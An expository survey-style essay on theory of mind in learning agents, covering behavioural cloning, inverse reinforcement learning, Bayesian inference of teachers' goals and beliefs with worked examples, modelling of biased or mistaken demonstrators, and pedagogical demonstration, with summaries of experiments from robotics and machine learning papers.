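# Theory of Mind in Learning Agents: Modelling Teachers' Intentions and Judging Sources

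## What it means for a learner to model its teacher

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to another agent and to use them to explain or predict its behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper about chimpanzees, and psychologists have since studied the ability at length in children and adults. Artificial agents come into it because they learn from others too: robots from people who show them a task, simulated agents from other simulated agents, language models from sources of every quality. Such a learner can copy what a teacher does. It can also try to work out what the teacher wants, believes and means to convey, and learn from that. ("Teacher" here covers any agent whose behaviour or advice a learner learns from, including one that has no idea anybody is watching.)

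*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) describes a table with three blocks: a green one and a red one close together, and a blue one further away. The teacher wants the blue block next to the green one and moves it there. But the blue block is now next to the red one too, so an onlooker cannot tell from the movement which neighbour mattered.

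A copying learner never considers that question. It learns from the demonstration that when the blocks are laid out this way, the arm goes to the blue block, grips it and carries it to the other two. This is enough to succeed on any table with the same layout, whichever goal the teacher had. But if the green and red blocks are at opposite ends of the table, the demonstration doesn't tell the copier where to go. It will still move, but where depends on accidents of its training.

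A goal-inferring learner considers two candidate goals, "blue beside green" and "blue beside red", and assigns a probability to each. It doesn't know which one the teacher intends, but it keeps track of that uncertainty, so it can wait for a second demonstration or ask a question. Once one goal is clearly more probable, the learner can plan towards it from layouts the teacher never showed.

### Cloning actions and inferring rewards

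A demonstration $d = ((s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n))$ is a sequence of states and actions that a teacher produces and a learner observes. A state describes the situation (e.g. where the blocks and the gripper are), and an action is what the teacher does in it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions, without inferring why the teacher took them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) writes its objective as minimising

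$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right],$$

where $a$ is the action the teacher took, $h$ is what the learner had observed up to that point, $g$ is the task, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy. The more probability the policy gives to the teacher's actual choices, the lower the loss. Note that $g$ appears as an input. If somebody labels each demonstration with its goal, a cloned policy can make use of the label, and the trouble with the blocks goes away. The trouble arises when the learner has to find the goal out for itself.

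*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that cloning assumes the expert acts optimally and the demonstrations alone reveal the right action for each state. Where that roughly holds, few methods are as simple, and cloning learns things that nobody knows how to write down, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup (an example from *Physical AI*). The same survey describes tasks that learners solved from human demonstrations when the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison had failed. But it warns that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success, because the policy may reach states that no demonstration covered.

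Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the reward function that the demonstrator appears to be pursuing. A reward function assigns a number to states or actions according to how desirable they are. A goal is about the simplest kind, a bonus for reaching one particular arrangement of the world. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, cloning learns the mapping from states to actions directly, while inverse reinforcement learning first recovers a reward and then works out a policy that maximises it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that recovering the reward is useful because it is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior". The goal "blue beside green", for example, is shorter than a list of arm movements, and it still applies after someone has rearranged the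 table.

Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains informally that there can be several different reasons for doing the same thing. In an extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every behaviour counts as optimal. More data of the same kind doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning also has to assume a particular relationship between what an agent wants and what it does, and a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the method is sensitive to prior knowledge and that the computation it needs grows disproportionately with the size of the problem.

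### Interpreting a teacher and deciding whether to learn from it

A learner can use a model of its teacher to interpret a demonstration, inferring from what the teacher did what it was trying to achieve and what it must have known. The learner can also use the model to decide how much to learn from that teacher.

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of following a friend to a restaurant. The friend may know a good restaurant but not be hungry, or she may be hungry but not know where to go. Following her helps only if she is both hungry and well informed. Even a learner that understands other people perfectly can have no reason to follow them. If it knows that a crowd is heading for a famous Italian restaurant but it is craving Asian food, it should go somewhere else.

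A learner can rate a source without any theory of mind. Many models of social learning keep a running estimate of how reliable each source has been and weight its signals accordingly, and others follow fixed rules such as copying the majority or the most successful. Ying and colleagues object that these accounts treat behaviour "as a signal to be weighted" when it is also evidence about the goals and beliefs that produced it. The objection is strongest when circumstances change. If the friend has already eaten, her record of finding good restaurants is little help in predicting where she is going tonight.

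They also suggest that the two uses may rest on one inference. A learner that has probabilities over what someone wants and knows can use those probabilities to compute how much it would gain by watching. That may be right, but the evidence comes from a treasure-hunting game in which the other characters pursued their own goals and had no motive to mislead, so it did not test trust in a source that might deceive. Until someone shows otherwise, it seems safest to treat reading demonstrations and choosing sources as separate abilities, and to ask for separate evidence of each.

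### Computing the probability of a goal

Bayesian goal inference makes the first use precise. The learner starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability $P(g)$ for each, which is its belief before it has seen anything. It then works out how probable the observed actions would be if the teacher were pursuing that goal, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(g \mid d) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

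Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$ is the probability that a teacher with goal $g$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and the product runs over all the steps of the demonstration. The sign $\propto$ means that the learner computes the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues derive the formula for a world in which every action has one certain outcome. If outcomes were random, the product would also include the probability of each state given the previous state and action, but these factors are the same for every goal, so they cancel in the division.

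The formula needs a value for $\pi$, and the learner can't look inside the teacher to get it. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues have the learner use its own policy, so that it effectively computes how likely it would be to act this way if it had that goal. This is economical, though presumably a learner that can't yet do the task makes a poor judge of someone who can. The commoner choice is a Boltzmann policy, a model of a noisy agent that picks better actions exponentially more often:

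$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a')}}$$

$C_g(s,a)$ is the cost that remains on the best route to $g$ after the agent takes action $a$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions open to it. The number $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer and closer to always taking the cheapest route. (The literature is careless with this name. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, divide by a parameter $\lambda$ that they call an inverse temperature, though it behaves as a temperature, and Ying and colleagues call $\beta$ a temperature, though it behaves as an inverse one. Anyone comparing papers should check which end of the scale means "random".)

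Take two goals, A and B, that the learner considers equally likely. A step to the left leaves a remaining cost of 3 if the teacher wants A and 5 if it wants B. A step to the right does the reverse. Set $\beta$ to 1. A teacher that wants A then steps left with probability

$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-5}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88,$$

and a teacher that wants B steps left with probability 0.12. The learner sees one step left. With equal priors, the probability of A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), which is again 0.88. If the teacher takes a second step with the same difference in costs, the learner multiplies in the same evidence once more. The odds in favour of A go from about 7.4 to 1 to about 55 to 1, and the probability of A rises to 0.98. A step to the right at that point, again with the costs reversed, would have undone the first step and put the learner back at 0.50.

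The priors can slow this inference considerably. A learner that initially gave A only a 10% chance would raise that to 45% after one step left and 86% after two. The assumed noise matters just as much. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the learner assumes the teacher moves almost at random, so one step left raises the probability of A only from 50% to 55%. $\beta$ can be interpreted only relative to the units of cost, since doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Ying and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.5 before looking at how people played, in a game where each move cost 3 points.

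In the blocks example, carrying the blue block over to the pair serves "blue beside green" and "blue beside red" equally well. Both goals therefore give the movement the same probability, and the learner stays at 50% whatever the value of $\beta$. If the teacher had instead moved the green block across to the blue one, away from the red, that would have been evidence for "blue beside green", because a teacher that wanted blue beside red would be wasting its effort. Under the Boltzmann policy, an agent whose reward is zero everywhere would act at random, so purposeful behaviour is evidence against that hypothesis too.

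The policy is limited in the kinds of error it allows. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses it and states that it covers unsystematic deviations from the best course but not other forms of imperfect rationality. It is a poor fit for a person who walks confidently to the wrong cupboard because she misremembers where the cups are. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) compares the Boltzmann agent with a model of planners who mistake their goals, plan too little or fumble an action. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model a teacher that plans a little, acts and plans again, and they infer goals even from attempts that fail or double back. Ying and colleagues replace $g$ with a pair, a goal and a belief about where things are, and infer both from the same product. All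 of these approaches keep Bayes' rule and change only what goes into $\pi$.

### Models of models

So far we have assumed a literal teacher, which simply pursues its goal, and a literal learner, which assumes that the teacher is doing so. A pedagogical teacher chooses demonstrations that make its goal easy to infer, so it has to model the learner. Ho and colleagues write that showing depends on "a demonstrator's inferences about an observer's inferences about doing". A pragmatic learner assumes that the teacher chose the demonstration in order to teach, so it models a teacher that models a learner. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, describe the same loop using research on children, who keep track of what a tutor believes about them while the tutor keeps track of what they know. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*,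 number the levels. A zeroth-order learner has beliefs only about the task, a first-order learner also models what the teacher believes, and a second-order learner models what the teacher believes about the learner. In their formalism, each agent's model of the world includes a model of the other agent one level down, until the bottom level, where an agent models nobody. In the lessons they study, the first level adds nothing because the teacher knows the rule it is teaching, so a model of its belief about the rule is just a model of the rule. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) gives a case where the second level is useful. A learner has already grasped that the mug goes behind the plate, but the teacher doesn't know this and keeps giving examples of it. A second-order learner can notice that the teacher's beliefs about it are out of date and tell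 the teacher. The recursion could go on indefinitely, but each level adds computation, and Callaghan and colleagues keep theirs manageable only by tracking the nested beliefs without solving the full planning problem.

### What a fair test needs

None of this shows that a learner with a teacher model does better than one without. Showing that would take an ablation, which runs the same learner on the same data with and without the teacher model and compares its scores on the task. But a learner may have no separate teacher model to remove. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that an agent can predict others perfectly while holding no explicit description of their mental states. An ablation therefore tests a theory-of-mind module, a separate component that represents or predicts other agents' mental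 states, rather than theory of mind as an ability.

It also matters what takes the module's place. In Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, an earlier version of the treasure-hunt study, the full model finished a game at an average cost of 76.7 points. The version that didn't reason about the other player's mind needed 83.7. This is the right sort of measure. But the reduced version always assumed that the other player shared its goal, and it went on watching until that player stopped or met one of the game's wizards. That is a crude model of another agent, and part of the gap may reflect how crude it is. (The standard errors are also above 4 points on each figure, though a comparison map by map might be sharper.)

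Learners are hard to compare on equal data when one of them models its teacher, because that learner often gets to say or ask more. Callaghan and colleagues faced this problem in a study where 30 people taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards. Their second-order learner sometimes made two statements in a row, one about what the teacher seemed to want it to know and one about what it still found uncertain. The zeroth-order learner could not make the first kind. To keep the richer feedback from determining the result by itself, they let the zeroth-order learner make two statements of the kind it could produce, in one condition when the second-order model would have done so and in another at random. People still placed more informative cards for the second-order learner. The lessons themselves changed much less, with only a marginally significant difference in how many cards teachers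 placed across the three conditions and sessions of about the same length.

Many studies of theory of mind score models on something other than task performance, usually how well they predict what people do. Ying and colleagues (2026) compare how many steps people and models spent watching other players, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The full model scores 0.89, and none of its ablated versions scores above 0.21. This is strong evidence about how people decide to watch others, but weak evidence that an artificial agent should do the same. People in this game watched and moved more than the model did, so an agent that matched them more closely could finish with fewer points.

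A learner can also predict accurately but fail to act on its predictions. Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time. Yet it scored 0.97 points a round below the best possible play, while random play would score 1 point below. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, it would have scored 0.05 points below. Riemer and colleagues call the predicting "literal" theory of mind and the acting "functional" (their "literal" is unrelated to literal teachers and learners). The models are old, and these numbers don't show what current ones can do, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gap between knowing and doing among the criticisms of how researchers test such systems.

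The remedy is to report separate scores for how often the learner infers the teacher's goal and how often it can reach the goals itself, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues do when they test simulated robots on block stacking.

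## Inferring a teacher's goals, beliefs and mistakes from demonstrations

A learner can learn from a failed demonstration if it works out what the teacher was attempting. *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff tried to show 18-month-old infants how to pull the end off a toy dumbbell, but his hand slipped every time. When the infants got the dumbbell, they pulled the end off, and if it was too large for them to hold, they tried other ways of removing it. Behavioural cloning on the same demonstrations would train a policy to reproduce the slip.

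A learner that infers goals can cope with failed demonstrations because a goal can explain an action even if the goal is never achieved. Pulling on a dumbbell makes sense for someone who wants it in two pieces but for almost nobody else, so a slip does little to reduce the learner's confidence in the right hypothesis.

Inference should also help when the surroundings change, and *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares it directly with cloning. Its system, ROTE, uses a language model to write short Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, then uses Bayes' rule to weight them by how well they fit. ROTE observed a simulated agent for 20 steps on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent then moved to a different grid, where ROTE, without revising its programs, predicted the next ten actions significantly better than a neural network trained by cloning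 (p < 0.001), although the network had trained on some 900 recordings of the same ten kinds of agent. ROTE also beat the network at predicting people who had been asked to act out the ten routines, though less decisively (p < 0.05 for the next action).

But ROTE infers routines, such as "patrol the walls counter-clockwise", and a routine needn't involve a goal. So the experiment supports inferring something more abstract than actions, but doesn't show that it has to be a goal. The experiment also measures only prediction, not success at a task.

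### When the teacher is wrong about the world

To infer a teacher's goal, a learner has to assume something about what the teacher believes. The easy assumption is that the teacher knows whatever the learner knows.

Suppose a woman leaves her office and walks past the café next door towards another one down the street. Both cafés are open and sell coffee, but only the far one sells cake. The learner considers two equally likely goals, coffee and cake. As in the earlier worked example, a step towards the place that suits her goal has probability 0.88 and a step away from it 0.12. If the learner assumes she knows the near café is open, one step past its door raises the probability of cake to 88%, a second raises it to 98%, and after ten steps the learner is practically certain that she wants cake.

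In fact she wanted coffee and wrongly believed that the near café was closed. Each step she took was reasonable given that belief but pushed the learner further towards the wrong answer, so if it buys her something the next day, it will bring cake.

The repair is to infer the goal $g$ and the belief $b$ together:

$$P(g, b \mid d) \;\propto\; P(g)\,P(b)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g, b)$$

The policy $\pi$ now gives the probability of an action for a teacher who wants $g$ and thinks the world is as $b$ describes. (Multiplying the two priors assumes that what she wants tells us nothing about what she believes. And if she learns something on the way, $b$ has to change from step to step.)

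Suppose the learner gives a 20% chance to her believing the near café is closed. After she takes one step past the door, it assigns 76% to cake, 15% to coffee with a false belief and 8% to coffee with a true one. Further steps soon rule out coffee with a true belief, but they can't separate the other two, because she would walk the same way whether she wanted cake or wanted coffee and thought the near café was closed. The probability of cake therefore never rises above 83%, a limit set entirely by the priors. If the learner had seen her read an out-of-date "closed" sign, and so gave the false belief a 90% chance, the probability of cake would level off at 53%.

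So joint inference protects the learner from false certainty, but the learner still needs more evidence to tell which explanation is true. It needs to know what the teacher could see, or to observe behaviour that is more likely under one explanation than another, such as the teacher walking into the near café as soon as somebody tells her it's open.

It also has to consider many more hypotheses. If she may believe each of 24 places to be open or closed, there are nearly 17 million possible combinations of beliefs for every goal. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) describes one way to reduce this number. A language model reads a description of the situation and writes an agent model that contains only the mental states needed for that situation, drawn from beliefs, goals, rewards and the costs of actions. If the agent can see everything, the model doesn't need a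 separate belief, since the belief would always match the world.

### Looking from the teacher's side of the table

Breazeal and colleagues had Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab, work out what its teacher could see. Leonardo kept one set of beliefs about the objects on a table for itself and another for the teacher. It used the same software for both, but to model the teacher's beliefs it first converted its sensor data to her viewpoint and left out anything she couldn't see. If a barrier hid a lit button from the teacher and the button then switched off, Leonardo changed its own record to "off" but kept its record of her belief at "on".

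In their scenario, the teacher wanted Leonardo to learn to "turn all the buttons on". There were four buttons, one red, one green and two blue, and barriers hid both blue ones from her but not from the robot. She pressed the green button and said the task was finished. Leonardo tried the task by pressing green, but she told it "not quite" and gave another demonstration. From her side of the table, everything now fitted the rule "press any button on". From Leonardo's side that rule was wrong, because two buttons were still off, and the best rule it could find was "press the buttons we can both see".

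Leonardo compared the two rules, found that they disagreed about the blue buttons, pointed at a blue button and looked at the teacher. She took down the barrier and confirmed that the blue buttons counted, and Leonardo pressed the one that was still off. The belief model allowed the robot to recognise that it needed to ask and to choose what to point at, but the teacher's answer settled what she meant. Breazeal and colleagues present this as a worked scenario, with no second robot for comparison and no statistics, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it would.

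Berlin, Gray and colleagues (2006) report the measurements in a companion study, *Perspective Taking*. They first tested people on four deliberately ambiguous tasks with foam building blocks. Twenty participants sat opposite a human teacher, and 21 saw still pictures of the same demonstrations with no teacher in them. In one task, the teacher put pegs into every block with a hole except a blue one, which a barrier hid from him. Someone who considers what he could see would learn "fill all the holes", while someone who doesn't might learn "fill all but blue". The table shows how many participants' answers fitted the teacher's perspective.

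| Task | Teacher present (of 20) | Pictures only (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the holes, with one block hidden from the teacher | 6 | 1 |
| Mark blocks, when some "belong" to the participant | 16 | 7 |
| Rebuild a row of building-like shapes | 12 | 0 |
| Rebuild the word "LiT", legible from the teacher's side | 14 | 0 |

The choice of rule differed between the groups on every task (p < 0.001). The groups differed in more than perspective, though, because people with a teacher showed what they had learned by building, while the others picked a picture. In the task with the hidden block, which is closest to Leonardo's problem, 13 of the 20 people with a teacher gave an answer that fitted neither rule.

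Berlin and colleagues then gave a simulated Leonardo the same four tasks, once with perspective taking and once without. The robot learned "fill all the holes" with perspective taking and "fill all but blue" without it. On every task, its rule matched the most popular rule among the corresponding group of people. This is a real ablation and an unusually early one. But the robot in this version preferred whatever rule made sense from the teacher's side and didn't ask questions, so the outcome follows closely from the design. The score also measures agreement with what people tended to choose, with one result per condition, and doesn't measure how many demonstrations the robot saved or how often it would go wrong with a new teacher.

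### Teachers who plan badly, give in or misjudge the controls

A teacher can have every fact right and still act badly. Many mistakes have a cause, and a learner that models the cause can learn from the mistake. The Boltzmann policy instead treats all bad actions as random slips.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a teacher that doesn't think far enough ahead. The teacher searches for a plan until it has explored a limited number of states, which varies at random. It then follows its partial plan to the most promising state it found and plans again from there. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. After each action, the learner discards hypotheses that fit badly and extends a plan only if the teacher has gone beyond the end of that plan, so it doesn't have to compute the best route to every goal in advance.

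They tested this in a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key can be used only once. In one run, the agent picks up a key that makes the yellow gem look like its likely goal, then turns back for a second key. The learner switches to the blue gem, since only an agent that wanted the blue gem and hadn't planned far enough ahead would need to go back. A Boltzmann learner keeps favouring the yellow gem because it treats walking back as another random mistake. In another run, the agent walks past the door to the red gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. It needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer get the blue gem, but the learner still infers that this was its goal.

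Over many such mazes, the learner with the planning model ranked the right gem first 74% of the time after a quarter of the agent's path, and also after three quarters. The ordinary Boltzmann learner never finished its calculations in this maze and stayed at 33%, which is chance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore gave a second Boltzmann learner an unfair advantage by showing it in advance which states the agents would visit. It was less accurate than the planning model after a quarter of the path, at 44%, but more accurate after three quarters, at 80%. The planning model was also faster, taking 0.86 seconds per step against 7 for the advantaged learner and 154 for the ordinary one. In a much smaller taxi world the order reversed, and the planning model was the slowest of the three.

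These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the suboptimal agents in the test used the same planning model and settings that the learner assumed. A fairer test used recordings of five people solving mazes or stacking lettered blocks into words. Late in the recordings, the learner ranked the right goal first 79% of the time for the mazes and 73% of the time for the blocks. In a pilot where eight people judged ten recordings, its estimates also correlated much more strongly with human judgements than the Boltzmann learner's did (0.89 against 0.51). The model infers only goals and plans, so it would still misread the woman outside the café.

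Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for temptation. They modelled temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $r$ that lies $t$ minutes away feels worth

$$\frac{r}{1 + kt}$$

and $k$ measures impatience. Take $k = 1$ and a man who sets out for a restaurant meal worth 10 to him, six minutes away. After four minutes his route passes a doughnut shop, and a doughnut is worth 6. When he leaves home, the meal feels worth 10/7, or about 1.4, and the doughnut 6/5, or 1.2, so he heads for the restaurant. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the meal 10/3, or about 3.3. He buys the doughnut.

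A learner that doesn't model temptation would conclude that he likes doughnuts better. A learner that includes hyperbolic discounting among its hypotheses can instead conclude that he likes them less but gave in to temptation. His route may support this. If there was a nearer doughnut shop in the other direction, a man who wanted a doughnut all along would have gone there. Evans and colleagues also distinguish a naive agent, which doesn't foresee that it will give in, from a sophisticated one, which does and may take a detour to avoid the shop. They gave the same kind of puzzle to human participants, who also explained the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour. This is evidence that the model resembles the way people interpret each other's behaviour, but it doesn't show that those interpretations are correct.

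In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied a third source of mistakes: false beliefs about dynamics, the rules by which actions change the world. Someone steering an unfamiliar vehicle may oversteer at every turn because she thinks it responds more sluggishly than it does. Her steering would be nearly optimal if the vehicle behaved as she imagines. The researchers first had people perform tasks with known goals and inferred what dynamics would make their actions sensible. They then used those dynamics to infer unknown goals. In simulations and in a study with 12 participants, this gave a more accurate model of what people intended. A system can also use the inferred dynamics to help a user by replacing her command with one that has the effect she expected.

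### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

Each kind of mistake that a learner allows for gives it another way to explain the same behaviour. The man with the doughnut may have given in to temptation, changed his mind, or believed that the restaurant was closed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that no amount of data, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, will settle which explanation is right.

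They split an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and blunders. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, many pairs fit perfectly, including these:

- The agent is fully rational, and its reward is 1 whenever it does what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 otherwise. Everything it does is exactly what it wants.
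- The agent is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what is worst for it, and its reward is the reverse of the one just described. It hates everything it does.
- The agent wants nothing. Its reward is zero everywhere, and its planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

The observer would like to dismiss these as absurd, and simplicity looks like the natural reason for doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let $(p^*, R^*)$ be the simplest pair that fits. A short routine that applies the planner to the reward turns this pair into $\pi$, so $\pi$ can be at most slightly more complex than the pair. Another short routine turns $\pi$ into any of the three absurd pairs. Together these give

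$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \;\le\; K(p^*, R^*) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that covers the two routines and doesn't depend on the agent. The absurd explanations are therefore always close to the simplest available. The true account of a person is probably more complex than they are, since it contains everything needed to work out the person's behaviour and, in addition, the division into wants and failings, which the behaviour doesn't contain. If so, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs.

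This is worse than the ambiguity of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner assumes a planner and only the reward is unknown. But the argument rules out learning preferences only from behaviour and simplicity. It leaves open what a learner could do with further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann conclude are necessary. People make such assumptions all the time, for example that someone who lost at chess was trying to win. The methods above also make them. Evans and colleagues give the learner a list of possible biases, and Reddy and colleagues give it tasks where the goal is known.

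In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how weak the assumptions could be. Instead of telling the learner which bias to expect, they had it learn the demonstrator's whole planning method as a neural network. To get around the impossibility result, they added information in one of two ways. In one version, the learner knew the true rewards for some tasks, so it could learn the planner from those and apply it to the rest. In the other, it assumed that demonstrators are roughly rational, so it started with a network that imitated an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The demonstrators were simulated agents in grid worlds, with biases such as short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting.

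The results were mixed. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and the errors from that approximation reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle ground between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of human biases. Networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so the approximation error could well be smaller now. A smaller error wouldn't reduce the need for outside information, because the impossibility argument holds even for an observer with unlimited data and computation.

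### Learned beliefs and programs in 2025 and 2026

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) obtain the outside information from a simulator. Their simulated pedestrians walk between 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed, and then goes to another of the same kind instead. A neural network receives 15 of the pedestrian's earlier walks and the first part of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then uses those estimates and the current path to predict the destination. The network is trained with the true preferences and beliefs, which the simulator records. The belief estimate is based on the idea that a pedestrian who used to visit a place often but has lately stopped may think it has closed.

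Halfway through a walk, the network predicts the right destination 36.3% of the time. Guessing the place the pedestrian has visited most is right 12.3% of the time, and a Bayesian learner with a Boltzmann policy, which infers goals but not beliefs, is right 34.8% of the time. By the end of the walk, the Bayesian learner reaches 93.1% and the network 55.6%, because the Bayesian learner assumes from the start that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, while the network has to learn this.

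The network infers something useful about minds, but apparently not much about beliefs. Doering and colleagues tested it on combinations of false beliefs absent from training. Given the whole walk, it reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for a network that had the same training on preferences and beliefs but didn't have to base its prediction on them. Yet when they removed the belief component and retrained, accuracy on the standard tests changed by less than one percentage point. Removing the preference component lowered accuracy sharply. Perhaps the belief component adds little because a record of where someone goes already reflects which places she avoids, whatever her reason.

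The belief estimates are weak. The network gets 76.1% of the individual beliefs right, but always answering "open" would get at least 79% right, because at least 19 of the 24 places are always believed open. Doering and colleagues prefer the F1 score for false beliefs, which combines the share of false beliefs the network finds with the share of its false-belief predictions that are correct. The network scores 33.3%, and they point out that always answering "open" would score zero. However, always answering "closed" would score between 20% and 31% if the eight patterns of belief in the data are equally common, so the network does only a little better than that.

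Its separate belief component allows an experiment that most networks don't. Doering and colleagues changed the component's estimates so that a pedestrian's destination was "believed closed" and the other places of the same kind were "believed open", and the predicted probability of that destination reliably fell. A learner could use this method to predict what a teacher would do if she were better informed, though it would first need to know what she believes now.

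ROTE models other agents as programs, without separate beliefs and goals. It uses Bayes' rule to infer a program in the same way that goal inference uses it to infer a goal. Each program specifies one action at each step, which gets probability $1-\epsilon$, and the other actions share the remaining $\epsilon$ equally. A program's prior is the probability that the language model would write it. Jha and colleagues compare ROTE with a language model that predicts actions directly and with AutoToM, a 2025 system in which a language model proposes goals and beliefs and Bayesian inference chooses among them. The table shows each method's best accuracy across three small open language models. The last column is calculated from the number of possible actions.

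| What the system predicts | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents on the grid, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People on the grid, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| The next tool a simulated household helper uses | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

AutoToM scored at the level of guessing in two of the three rows, and with two of the three language models it scored exactly zero everywhere, which is worse than guessing. It seems to have failed to run properly on small models, so we can't learn much from these scores about how well joint inference about goals and beliefs would do when it works.

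Jha and colleagues also report that, on average, ROTE predicts people's actions about as well as other people do. In the comparison, 25 participants watched recordings and predicted the next five actions. Unlike ROTE, they had seen three earlier recordings of the same player. ROTE did better than people on repetitive routines such as moving in an L-shape, but much worse when the player had a goal, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner.

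ROTE writes 30 programs before it makes its first prediction, so for a single action it is slower than a cloned network or a language model that answers directly. Running the programs then takes almost no computation, while methods that consult a language model must do so again at every step, so ROTE is orders of magnitude faster for long sequences.

Jha and colleagues suggest that if a belief is just a disposition to act, then predicting how someone will act, and how her behaviour will change, amounts to inferring her beliefs. That may be enough to predict what the woman on her way to the far café will do, since the program "walk past the first café and enter the second" gets every step right. But that program gives a learner no reason to tell her that the first café is open.

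## Demonstrations meant to teach, and learners that expect them

The woman walking past the near café isn't trying to communicate anything. If she knew that someone was watching to learn what she wanted, she might stop and point at a picture of a cake. Teachers often adjust their behaviour like this. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a cook preparing a chicken for dinner washes her hands after touching the raw meat, but if she is teaching a beginner, she also makes sure that he sees her do it, because he may not know that raw meat is dangerous.

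A learner can benefit in two ways from a demonstration meant to teach. The demonstration contains more information about the task than an ordinary one, which can help even a literal learner. A learner that knows the teacher chose the demonstration can also learn by working out why she chose it over others. There is good evidence for the first benefit. The second is easy to derive in theory but has been harder to find in experiments.

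### Showing and doing

In Ho and colleagues' model, a pedagogical teacher imagines a literal learner. For each demonstration $d$ that she could give, she works out how much probability this learner would then assign to the true reward function $r$, and she favours demonstrations for which that probability is high:

$$P_{\text{show}}(d \mid r) = \frac{P_{\text{literal}}(r \mid d)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{d'} P_{\text{literal}}(r \mid d')^{\alpha}}$$

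The sum is over all the demonstrations she could give, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly she favours those that would work well. She picks at random when $\alpha = 0$, and in proportion to how well each demonstration would work when $\alpha = 1$. As $\alpha$ grows, she comes closer to always giving the best one.

The best demonstration needn't be the most typical. Someone teaching the concept "even number" could give the examples 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. If she drew even numbers at random from a fixed list, allowing repeats, both sets would be equally probable. But after the first set, a learner would probably think she meant the number 2.

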